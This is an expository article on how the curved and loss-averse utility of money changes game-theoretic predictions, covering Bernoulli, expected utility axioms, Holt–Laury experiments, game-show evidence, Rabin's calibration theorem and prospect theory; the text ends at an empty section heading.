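# Nonlinear and Non-Monotonic Utility of Money and Its Effect on Game-Theoretic Predictions

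## Money payoffs, utility payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people make choices and the result for each depends on what the others do. Its predictions depend on payoffs, which are numbers representing how much each player likes each possible result. People who apply the theory often use sums of money as payoffs because they can observe money directly, unlike preferences. But people do not value money in proportion to its amount. An extra $1,000 usually matters less to someone who already has a lot, and losing a sum often matters more than winning it. In some settings, people even turn down the larger of two sums. A game with monetary payoffs can therefore have a different solution from the game the players are actually playing.

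The habit of equating money with utility is as old as game theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book established the field, assumed for simplicity that everyone in their economy pursues money, and that money is equal in quantity to whatever satisfaction each person wants. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) still introduces its subject as a model of "interaction between profit maximising players". Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved the theorem that shows how strong this assumption is.

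### Expected value and the St Petersburg game

The oldest rule for pricing a gamble is to use its expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. In an example from Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015), a gamble pays $30 with probability 1/3, $45 with probability 5/9 and $90 with probability 1/9. Its expected value is 10 + 25 + 10 = $45. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between this gamble and $45 for sure.

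In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game that makes the rule look absurd. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* treats as standard, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, and 2^n dollars if on toss number n. The game ends at toss n with probability 1/2^n, so each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value. Because the number of tosses has no limit, the expected value is infinite. But the player has a 3/4 chance of winning $4 or less, and hardly anyone would pay much to play.

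One reply is that no bank could honour the promise. In *Daniel Bernoulli's Utility*, Lynn considers a version whose prizes start at $1 and caps the prize at about $2 billion, roughly the largest American lottery jackpot. The expected value drops to $16.50. The cap removes the infinity, but the rule still has the problem of setting the same price for everybody.

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli addressed that problem in 1738 in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (English translation 1954). He describes a very poor man who obtains a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing with equal chances, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the man would be sensible to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The ticket is the same for both men, so the difference must lie in what the ducats are worth to each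 of them, which Bernoulli called utility.

He also supposed that a small gain dx adds utility in proportion to its size and in inverse proportion to the person's existing fortune x, so that dy = b·dx/x. Summing these increments makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth, so going from 100 ducats to 200 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

Under this law, even a fair bet makes the player worse off. Someone who owns 100 ducats and stakes 50 on a coin toss ends up with either 50 or 150. A sure fortune of √(50 × 150), or just under 87 ducats, has the same utility as the bet has on average, so the bet is as bad as losing about 13 ducats. For someone who owns 200 ducats, the same bet is as bad as losing just over six. Bernoulli applied the same method to the St Petersburg game, with prizes starting at one ducat. The game is worth two ducats to someone who owns nothing, about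 four to someone who owns 100, and about six to someone who owns 1,000.

Gabriel Cramer had proposed a similar solution in a letter of 1728, which Bernoulli quotes, using a square root in place of the logarithm. The expected utility of the game is then ½√1 + ¼√2 + ⅛√4 + …, which comes to about 1.71, the utility of about 2.9 ducats. The two numbers are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 2.9 as the expected utility, but 2.9 is the equivalent sum of money.

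Neither curve fully resolves the paradox. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that raising the prizes enough to offset the curve's flattening makes the sum infinite again. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational person's utility must have an upper limit. Bernoulli's basic idea still holds, and the dispute matters very little for games with prizes of ordinary size.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

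Bernoulli took it for granted that people should average utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the averaging from conditions on a person's preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out four:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if C is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A.
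- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then swapping A for B inside a larger gamble, and leaving the rest alone, does not make that gamble worse.

A person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns each outcome a number, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

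The proof that such numbers exist also gives a method for finding them. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer them a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until they find the lottery exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that probability is 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the scale. Bangkok then gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5.

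The second scale is 1 + 4u. Utility is unique up to transformations of this kind, u → a + bu with b greater than zero. Denti's *Expected Utility* (2015) proves this by taking two outcomes that the person ranks differently. Any outcome between them is exactly as good as one particular mix of the two, and the proportions of that mix depend only on the person's preferences. Every utility function that fits those preferences must therefore place the outcome the same fraction of the way from the worse outcome to the better one. A similar argument covers outcomes outside the interval. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in their zero and unit. Because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, the theorem gives no basis for comparing one person's 10 with another's.

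A nonlinear change to the utility scale can change which choice is best, even if the outcomes stay in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. If carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry without it has 10, then leaving it at home has expected utility 4, so taking it is better. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but leaving the umbrella is now better, with expected utility 4.4 against 4 for taking it.

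Dollars are another scale of this kind. They correctly represent a person's utility only if u is linear in money, that is, only if the person is risk neutral.

The theorem does not require u to be linear in money. If u is concave, so that its slope falls as the amount grows, the person is risk averse and prefers a gamble's expected value for sure to the gamble itself. If u is convex, so that its slope rises, the person is risk seeking and prefers the gamble. Bonanno writes that rationality "does not and cannot dictate" which of these a person should be. Bernoulli, by contrast, held that anyone who stakes any part of their fortune on a fair game acts irrationally. He did notice an exception to his own curve: a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value the second 2,000 more than a poorer man would. The axioms also don't determine whether losses affect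 u in the same way as gains, or whether u rises with money at every point.

People often violate the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais found the best-known violation in 1953. Imagine 100 numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 tickets pay $2,400, where the remaining tickets pay nothing. The first choice requires 0.34u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0). The second requires it to be smaller. No utility function satisfies both conditions, whatever its shape, so replacing money with utilities will not correct every failed prediction.

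### Certainty equivalents

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum that a person values as much as the gamble. It converts expected utility back into dollars. For a person with u(x) = √x, a fair coin flip for $100 or nothing has expected utility ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A sure $25 also has utility 5, so the flip is worth $25 to this person, half its expected value. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the certainty equivalent. With u(x) = 3 + 2√x, the expected utility is 13, which is again the utility of $25.

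Two risk-averse people can choose differently between the same options, depending on how curved their utility functions are. Bonanno compares a sure $28 with an even chance of $10 or $50, which has an expected value of $30. A person with square-root utility values the gamble at about $26.20 and takes the $28, while a person with the less curved utility function u(x) = x^0.8 values it at about $28.50 and gambles.

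These calculations apply u to the prize alone. If a person with $10,000 in the bank applies the square root to total wealth instead, the coin flip for $100 is worth about $49.94, almost its full expected value. Bernoulli accepted that the old rule remains approximately valid when the stakes are tiny compared with the player's fortune. Only measurement can settle how curved people's valuations are at the stakes they really face, and whether they think in terms of prizes or total wealth. This section uses the square root because it makes the arithmetic easy.

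### Games, dominance and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, the outcome of each combination of strategies, and each player's preferences over the outcomes. A game with two players and a few strategies fits in a payoff table, with one player's strategies as rows and the other's as columns. In Bonanno's example, taken from the British television show *Golden Balls*, Sarah and Steven each secretly choose to split or steal a $100,000 jackpot. The first sum in each cell is Sarah's.

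| | Steven splits | Steven steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Sarah splits** | $50,000, $50,000 | $0, $100,000 |
| **Sarah steals** | $100,000, $0 | $0, $0 |

Bonanno calls this a "game-frame" rather than a game because the monetary payoff table lists sums of money but not the players' preferences. If Sarah cares only about her own winnings, stealing weakly dominates splitting, because it leaves her better off if Steven splits and no worse off if he steals. But suppose Sarah likes the even split best and would rather Steven get the money than nobody get it. Then splitting is better for her whatever Steven does, so stealing is a strictly dominated strategy. The monetary payoff table is the same in both cases.

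A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose Sarah and Steven both care only about their own winnings. Both stealing is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to splitting would still get nothing. The two cells in which one steals and the other splits are equilibria for the same reason. Both splitting is not an equilibrium, because either player could double their winnings by stealing.

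Some games have no equilibrium in which each player chooses a single action. Suppose Ann and Ben each show heads or tails, and Ann wins $100 if the coins match, while Ben wins $100 if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by switching. The solution is a mixed strategy, a plan to choose among actions at random with stated probabilities. If Ben shows heads with probability q, Ann wins with probability q by showing heads and 1 − q by showing tails. At q = ½, both actions are equally good for her, and the same is true for Ben if Ann shows heads half the time. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for each player to show heads with probability ½.

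We can find a dominated action by knowing only how Sarah ranks the outcomes. But once an opponent randomises, each of her actions is a gamble, and the payoffs must be von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities for their averages to show which action she prefers.

### Putting money where utility belongs

A player can take $40 for sure or choose a risky action that pays $100 or nothing, depending on whether an opponent goes left or right. The table shows only this player's money payoffs, with their square-root utilities in brackets.

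| | Opponent goes left | Opponent goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | $40 (6.32) | $40 (6.32) |
| **Risky** | $100 (10) | $0 (0) |

The opponent decides by flipping a coin. The risky action pays $50 on average and the safe one pays $40, so an analyst who averages the dollars predicts that the player will take the risk. But for a player with square-root utility, the risky action has an average utility of 5, the same as a certain $25, and the safe one has a utility of 6.32, so that player takes the $40.

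Money and square-root utility both rank $100 above $40 and $40 above nothing, but $40 is 40% of the way from nothing to $100 in money and 63% of the way in utility. These fractions are also the probabilities of left at which the player would be indifferent between the two actions. An analyst using the money payoffs therefore expects the risky action whenever the probability of left is above 40%, but the player takes it only when that probability is above 63%. Between 40% and 63%, the analyst predicts the wrong action.

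If the player has square-root utility, the safe action is the best response to the coin flip. Choosing it is therefore no evidence that the player cannot work out an average, mistrusts the coin, or is not the rational agent that game theory assumes. An analyst might draw one of these conclusions by mistakenly treating the money amounts as the player's payoffs.

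## How the value of an extra dollar falls as amounts grow

Economists measure the curvature of a person's utility function by watching them choose between gambles. They usually start from a family of curves with one adjustable number,

u(x) = x^(1−r),

where r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At r = 0 the person is risk neutral, r = 0.5 gives square-root utility, and a negative r gives a convex curve. If r is greater than 1, x^(1−r) falls as x rises, so economists divide it by 1 − r to turn it the right way up. The slope of the curve is then x^(−r). The formula breaks down at r = 1, but a slope of 1/x is the slope of the logarithm, so the logarithm fills the gap. Bernoulli's utility function is the case r = 1.

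The table shows how much an extra dollar and Bonanno's even chance of $10 or $50 are worth at different values of r.

| r | Value of an extra dollar after the amount doubles | Certainty equivalent of an even chance of $10 or $50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of what it was | $30.00 |
| 0.3 | 81% | $27.74 |
| 0.5 | 71% | $26.18 |
| 1 | 50% | $22.36 |
| 2 | 25% | $16.67 |

Multiplying every prize by 20 multiplies every utility in this family by the same number, 20^(1−r), so the person's choices stay the same. Someone who prefers a sure $28 to the gamble in the table must also prefer a sure $560 to an even chance of $200 or $1,000. Experimenters can test this prediction by raising the stakes.

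### Ten choices between two lotteries

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, ran the best-known test. Each participant made ten choices between two lotteries. Option A paid either $2.00 or $1.60, so its payoff varied little, while option B paid either $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same for both options, and it rose by one in ten with each choice, from one in ten in the first to certainty in the tenth. The experimenters then drew one of the ten choices at random and paid out the option the participant had picked.

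A risk-neutral person picks A in the first four rows and B in the rest. In row 5, for example, A is worth $1.80 on average and B about $1.98. A person with square-root utility (r = 0.5) stays with A for two more rows. For this person, the expected utility of A is 1.35 in row 6 and that of B is 1.30, but in row 7 they are 1.37 and 1.47. Six safe choices therefore imply an r between 0.41 and 0.68. Some people (28 of 212 on their first attempt) went back to A after choosing B, so Holt and Laury counted each person's safe choices instead of looking for a single switching row.

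The first 175 participants were students and business-school staff at three American universities. After the low-stakes menu, they saw it again with every prize multiplied by 20, so A paid $40 or $32 and B paid $77 or $2. Some chose between imaginary prizes, some between real ones, and about half did both. Before playing for real money at the higher stakes, they had to give up what they had just won, and nobody refused. The table shows how many people fell into each range of r.

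| Safe choices | Range of r | Low stakes, real | 20 times, hypothetical | 20 times, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | below −0.15 | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 9% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

About two-thirds of people were risk averse even when the top prize was under $4, although many economists had assumed that people would be close to risk neutral over such small sums. People also became more cautious as real stakes grew. Of the 150 people who played for 20 times the money, 84 made more safe choices than before and 20 made fewer, and the average rose from 5.2 safe choices to 6.0. Holt and Laury then tested two small groups at even higher stakes. At 50 times the original stakes, 19 people averaged 6.8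 safe choices, and at 90 times, 18 people averaged 7.2. In the last group, option B paid either $346.50 or $9. Six of the 18 refused it in every row where they could end up with the $9, even when the chance of that was only one in ten.

Hypothetical prizes had no such effect. Their averages were 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3 at the three higher levels, about the same as for a few real dollars. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had defended hypothetical questions in 1979 on the grounds that people often know how they would behave in a real choice. These participants predicted their own behavior poorly, mostly by underestimating how cautious they would be with real money.

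The value of r isn't constant. Holt and Laury cite estimates between 0.44 and 0.67 from auctions and games. In their own data, a value of about 0.3, with some allowance for mistakes, fits the low-stakes choices well but is too low for the higher-stakes ones. A common alternative, the exponential curve u(x) = −exp(−ax), predicts too much caution as stakes rise. If a is set to give the five safe choices typical of low stakes, the curve predicts nine at 20 times the stakes, where people made six.

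Holt and Laury combined the two curves into one, u(x) = (1 − exp(−a·x^(1−r)))/a, and estimated r = 0.269 and a = 0.029. The relative risk aversion of this curve at an amount x is r + a(1 − r)x^(1−r), or about 0.30 at $2, 0.58 at $40 and 1.2 at $180. The curve fits the average choices closely at all four levels of real stakes, although few people were tested at the highest level.

### Stakes of up to €5 million

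Television companies can afford to offer people a choice between €100,000 and a coin flip, which no university can. In the game show *Deal or No Deal*, a contestant picks one of 26 closed briefcases, which contain prizes ranging in the Dutch version from €0.01 to €5,000,000. The contestant then opens other briefcases in rounds, ruling out the prizes inside them. After each round, a "banker" offers a sure sum for the contestant's briefcase. The game requires hardly any skill, the probabilities are known, and the banker's offers follow a predictable pattern, starting below a tenth of the average remaining prize and approaching the full average in the late rounds.

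In *Deal or No Deal?*, Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) studied the choices of 151 game-show contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. Most were moderately risk averse. No German or American contestant accepted less than half of the average remaining prize. Across the three countries, many contestants rejected offers of at least 70% of the average when it was above €100,000. The Dutch, who played for by far the largest sums, settled for 76% of the average remaining prize, while Germans settled for about 92% and Americans for about 91%. This fits with risk aversion rising modestly with the stakes, but the three shows also chose their contestants differently.

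Post and colleagues fitted the same type of curve as Holt and Laury, allowing for the contestant's existing wealth. For the Dutch contestants, the curve implies that an even chance of €1,000 or nothing is worth about €497, almost its full expected value of €500. The same gamble is worth about €4,730 for a prize of €10,000, but only about €70,500 for a prize of €1,000,000, which the researchers consider implausibly low.

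The curve Holt and Laury estimated in the laboratory gives very different values. If we extend it past the range they tested, an even chance of $1,000 or nothing is worth about $75. People with that curve would generally have taken the banker's offer in the first round of the show, but no contestant did.

Contestants' choices also depended on how the game had gone so far. A Dutch contestant called Frank lost the last big prize late in the game and was left with two briefcases, one containing €10 and the other €10,000. The banker offered €6,000, more than the average of €5,005. Frank refused it and went home with €10. A German contestant called Susanne had been very lucky and had €100,000 and €150,000 left. She refused a sure €125,000 and won the €150,000. Among the Dutch, contestants with average luck accepted 31% of offers, unlucky ones 14% and lucky ones 25%.

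A utility function that rises more slowly as the stakes grow could explain why unlucky contestants, who had less left to play for, took more risks, but not why lucky ones did too. When Post and colleagues had students play the game with prizes that differed by a factor of ten, the size of the prizes mattered less than the students' earlier luck in the game. This is evidence that people judge sums against a moving reference point.

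### Rabin's calibration theorem

In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved a theorem that explains why the laboratory curve went wrong over large sums. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, which sounds like ordinary caution. If they maximise expected utility, and their utility u is a concave function of final wealth, then they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a billion dollars.

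The proof requires only the refusal and some arithmetic. It divides the person's possible wealth into consecutive $110 blocks, with one boundary at their present wealth.

1. At each boundary the person would refuse the small bet. The $110 above the boundary therefore adds no more utility than the $100 just below it.
2. That $100 is the upper part of a $110 block. Since the curve gets flatter as it rises, the $10 left out at the bottom is the most valuable part, so the upper $100 is worth at most 100/110 of the whole block. Each block is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the one beneath it.
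3. Call the utility of the block just below present wealth 1. The blocks above are worth at most 10/11, then (10/11)², then (10/11)³, and so on. Even if there are infinitely many, they add up to no more than 10. No gain can be worth more than that.
4. Going down, the blocks are worth at least 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on. Nine of them cover a loss of $990 and add up to more than 13.5.

A loss of $1,000 therefore lowers utility by more than 13.5, while no gain can raise it by more than 10. The person would also refuse the bet if the loss were $880, because eight $110 blocks are enough for the loss to outweigh any gain.

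The theorem works because refusing a small bet shows how much the value of an extra dollar falls over a small change in wealth, and the person refuses the bet at every level of wealth. That value has to fall by at least an eleventh for each $110 of wealth, so it halves about every $800. If someone became $8,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth about a thousandth of what it was before, and nobody's attitude to money changes that fast.

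Others noticed this before Rabin. Gelman, in *It's as if you went into a bathroom in a bar*, says he used a similar example in his statistics classes in the 1990s, and one of his readers traced the mathematics to a 1988 paper by the Swedish philosopher Hansson. Gelman still thinks expected utility is a good guide to how people ought to choose, but he objects when analysts see someone prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing and conclude that the person's utility of money must be sharply curved. Another reader suggested that people may instead want to keep enough cash for the bus home, doubt that the other side will pay, or care how accepting or refusing a bet makes them look. If so, the monetary payoffs omit some of what matters to people, and changing the curve of their utility of money is the wrong way to account for it.

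### Is utility about wealth or winnings?

Rabin and the economist Richard Thaler concluded that expected utility theory was an implausible account of how people choose. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, object that the theorem refutes only the version of the theory in which outcomes are levels of final wealth. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not specify what the outcomes of a gamble are, so they could also be gains and losses, which Cox and Sadiraj call income.

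The difference matters in the first step of the proof, which moves the person from one level of wealth to the next and uses their refusal of the bet at each. If utility depends on final wealth, we learn about a new stretch of the curve from each refusal. If it depends only on winnings, every refusal involves the same two points, −100 and +110, so we learn no more from refusals at a million levels of wealth than from one.

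Cox and Sadiraj give an example of a curve that avoids absurd results for both kinds of bet. Utility is y^0.9 for winnings y of $1 or more, and the straight line 0.9y + 0.1 below that. A person with this curve won't risk $100 unless the possible gain is at least about $149, so they refuse the bet that offers $110. But they will risk $1,000 for a gain of about $1,917, and $1,680 for about $3,412.

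Some evidence suggests that people do think in terms of winnings. In Holt and Laury's experiment, 46 people won the $77 prize before their last round with the low-stakes menu. In that round, 21 of them made the same number of safe choices as at the start, 11 made more and 14 fewer. In the Dutch game show, the estimated wealth that contestants added to their prizes was about €75,000, which is three years of a typical Dutch household's income and far less than a lifetime's. For the German contestants, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero.

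A utility function of winnings alone cannot describe how getting richer changes someone's attitude to risk, which was Bernoulli's subject. Cox and Sadiraj therefore propose a function of wealth and winnings as separate quantities, so wealth can affect caution without being added to the prize. Their function also allows inconsistency, because a person might choose differently when the same final outcomes are described as gains on top of a smaller sum.

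The problem remains even if we give up expected utility. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments like Rabin's apply to general theories that don't average utilities by probability. Cox and Sadiraj make a similar case with gambles in which every outcome is a gain. Suppose that, for every x above $100, someone would rather have $x for sure than an even chance of $(x − 100) or $(x + 110). Under any of their three versions of expected utility, this person must prefer a sure $6,000 to an even chance of $4,000 or any other sum, however large.

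Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's main alternative to expected utility, has the same problem with a slightly different small gamble. Rabin suspected that people refuse small bets because they weigh losses more heavily than gains, but these examples involve no losses, so loss aversion can't solve the problem. Cox and Sadiraj leave open the empirical question of whether people are this cautious at every x.

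Someone analysing a game should measure the curvature of utility at that game's stakes. Square-root utility applied to prizes may describe players well when they compete for $10 and badly when they compete for $10,000. Any reasonable curve applied to total wealth is almost straight over $10, so it would predict risk-neutral play, which experiments with small stakes mostly don't find.

### Where the curve may bend upwards

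Someone with a concave utility curve never accepts a fair bet, but people buy lottery tickets at much worse than fair odds. Many of them also buy insurance, which costs more on average than it pays out. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage tried to explain both habits with one utility function. Their curve is concave at low levels of wealth, convex in the middle and concave again at the top. A household near the upper end of the first concave range insures its home because a fire would reduce its wealth to a level where each lost dollar matters more. It also buys a lottery ticket because a big prize would raise its wealth through the convex range, where each extra dollar adds more utility than the last. Friedman and Savage suggested that the two concave ranges might correspond to social classes, with a move into the higher class changing a household's life more than a rise in income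 within its class, which only makes life a little more comfortable.

Harry Markowitz pointed out in 1952 that this curve implies people of middling wealth should be eager to bet on a coin toss that would leave them either rich or poor, which few of them want to do. He moved the bends so that they depended on each person's customary wealth. His curve is convex for modest gains and concave for large ones. For losses, it is concave at first and convex when they are very large.

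Markowitz tested the idea by asking acquaintances whether they would prefer a sure sum or a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much. They tended to gamble when the sure sum was 10 cents and to take the sure sum when it was $1 million. These choices were hypothetical. Holt and Laury later found risk aversion over a few real dollars, but their gambles did not offer a small chance of winning ten times a sure sum.

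Convex stretches can also come from a person's circumstances. For example, a tenant may have $500 and face eviction tomorrow unless they pay $1,000. Keeping the $500 means certain eviction, while a double-or-nothing coin toss gives an even chance of keeping the flat. If the flat matters much more than the cash, the tenant should take the toss, even at somewhat worse odds. Bernoulli's rich prisoner was in the same position. Once the rent is paid, the same tenant may be as cautious as anyone.

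Having something to fall back on has a similar effect. The player with square-root utility took a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing because the $40 had a utility of 6.32 and the gamble had an expected utility of 5. If the player can take $25 instead after seeing the result, the worst result of the gamble has a utility of 5 rather than 0, and the gamble's expected utility rises to ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. The safe action still has a utility of 6.32, since a player with $40 wouldn't swap it for $25. The player now gambles, although their feelings about money haven't changed.

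Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) prove in *Outside options and risk attitude* that this holds in general. Write v(x) for a person's true utility from an outcome x, and k for the utility of the fallback, which they call an outside option. The person will use whichever is better, so each outcome is worth max{v(x), k}. This value stays flat until v(x) exceeds k and then rises with v(x), so it is a convex function of v(x). If the fallback is uncertain or might not be available, we average max{v(x), k} over the possible values of k, and an average of convex functions is still convex. Applying a convex function to a person's utility always makes them act as if they were less risk averse. The argument requires the fallback to be statistically independent of the gamble.

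They also prove the converse, that any reduction in a person's risk aversion could have come from an outside option. An observer who sees only choices can't tell a bold person from a cautious one with a safety net, so risk aversion estimated from those choices is a lower limit on the true amount. Bankruptcy law, a public health service and the chance to quit a job all work as outside options. If players have such an option and the payoff table leaves it out, they will look more willing to take risks than their utility of money can explain.

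### Income and reported happiness

Everything so far has inferred utility from choices. Many people first encounter the idea that money matters less and less in research that compares people's incomes with how they say they feel. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function instead summarises which gambles a person prefers, and someone could prefer more money without being any happier for having it.

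*High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) used more than 450,000 responses to a daily survey of American residents in 2008 and 2009. The survey measured life evaluation by asking people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. It measured emotional well-being with yes-or-no questions about the day before, such as whether they had smiled a lot or felt a lot of stress.

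Life evaluation rose steadily with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same increase. It kept rising at the top, where households with more than $120,000 a year rated their lives 0.23 points higher than those with $90,000 to $120,000. Emotional well-being also rose with income at first, but it was almost identical in the two top groups. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that it stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. That famous figure is only the midpoint of the $60,000 to $90,000 income bracket.

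The plateau did not appear when people reported their feelings as they went about their day. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, collected 1,725,994 such reports from 33,391 employed American adults. Both their feelings in the moment and their overall evaluations of their lives rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it. Killingsworth argued that yes-or-no questions about yesterday may be a poor guide to what people felt.

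Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the disagreement with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, and the three published their answer in 2023. They split the people in Killingsworth's data by how happy they were and found differences that his averages had hidden. Among the least happy, roughly the bottom fifth, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. In the middle it rose steadily with the logarithm of income, and among the happiest it rose faster at high incomes.

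The earlier survey used yes-or-no questions, which can't record that a happy person has become happier, and about 85% of its respondents already reported plenty of positive feeling. It therefore mostly measured how income relates to unhappiness, which does seem to stop falling above some income.

A later international analysis, *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* (2023), looked at life evaluation over a much wider range of incomes. The benefit of a given percentage increase in income was greatest at about $665 a year, near the World Bank's global poverty line. It shrank at higher incomes but never disappeared. If that is right, life evaluation flattens even faster than a logarithm once people escape extreme poverty.

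The logarithm from these surveys matches r = 1 and Bernoulli's guess, but it may not describe how players value the payoffs in a game. The surveys compare different people who have long been used to their incomes, so they do not show what happens when someone wins or loses a sum. Kahneman and Deaton note that the pleasure of a raise tends to fade as people adapt to it, so two strangers whose incomes differ by $100,000 differ less in well-being than we would expect from imagining them swapping places.

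Annual income is also the wrong scale for most games. A $100 prize adds about 0.13% to an income of $75,000, and the logarithm is practically straight over so small a change. Utility that is logarithmic in annual income would therefore predict almost perfect risk neutrality in Holt and Laury's low-stakes experiment, where two-thirds of people were risk averse.

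## Reference points and loss aversion

Frank, the game-show contestant who refused €6,000 and went home with €10, seems to have compared the offer with the larger prizes he had just lost. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) bases choice on such comparisons by assigning value to gains and losses from a reference point instead of to final wealth. Its value curve is steeper for losses than for gains. It also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are usually lower than the probabilities but can be higher for unlikely events.

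### The value function and the weighting function

The numbers that researchers most often put into the theory come from a small experiment. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums over three one-hour sessions, for a flat fee of $25. They then estimated the two curves for each student and took the median of each parameter. The resulting value function is

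v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x,
v(−x) = −2.25 · x^0.88 for a loss of x.

The loss aversion coefficient λ is 2.25, so losing a sum matters 2.25 times as much as gaining it. The exponent flattens the curve in both directions. A gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a gain of $200 a value of 105.9, so the second $100 adds less than the first. Likewise, losing a second $100 hurts less than losing the first, which gives people a reason to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss.

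The weighting function turns a probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

| Probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 95% | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Together, the curves describe how 22 of the 25 students chose. They took risks when gains were unlikely and avoided risks when gains were likely, and did the opposite for losses. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at only $78. The same student considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as a certain loss of $8, and a 95% chance as bad as a certain loss of $84. The extra weight people give to small probabilities can explain why they buy both lottery tickets and insurance, without Friedman and Savage's bend in the utility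 of wealth.

When a gamble has several possible gains, converting each probability into a weight separately can produce absurd results. Suppose a gamble has ten equally likely prizes, all just under $100. Each would get a weight of 0.19, so the weights would total almost 1.9 and the gamble would seem better than a sure $100. The 1979 theory avoided this by assuming that people first discard any option that is obviously worse. The 1992 version instead applies the curve to the chance of winning at least a given amount. If a gamble pays $200 with probability 10%, $100 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing, the $200 gets a weight of w(0.1), or 0.19, and the $100 gets w(0.2) − w(0.1), or 0.07.

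### A coin toss for $100 or −$50

Suppose someone can toss a fair coin to win $100 or lose $50. The toss has an expected value of $25.

In prospect theory, the gain contributes 0.42 × 57.5 = 24.2. Losing $50 has a value of −2.25 × 31.3 = −70.4, which contributes −31.9 after weighting. The total is −7.7, the same value as a certain loss of about $4, so the theory predicts the person will refuse the toss. Loss aversion is responsible for the refusal, because with λ = 1 and everything else unchanged, the toss would be worth about $14.

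To use square-root utility, we have to decide what money to include, because a loss counted by itself, such as −50, has no real square root. In the table, we apply the function to everything the person owns.

| Method | Value of the toss |
|---|---|
| Expected value | +$25.00 |
| Square-root utility, owning $1,000 | +$23.63 |
| Square-root utility, owning only $50 | −$12.50 |
| Prospect theory | −$4.07 |

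A person with square-root utility of wealth refuses the toss only if the $50 is a large part of what they own. In prospect theory, their wealth makes no difference as long as they see the outcomes as a gain of $100 and a loss of $50.

The median parameters exaggerate the students' caution about this kind of bet. The median student would risk losing $50 if the possible gain was at least $101, but the formulas require a gain of about $137. Each parameter is a separate median, so perhaps no student had all of them. An analyst who combines them could predict too many refusals.

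### Estimating λ

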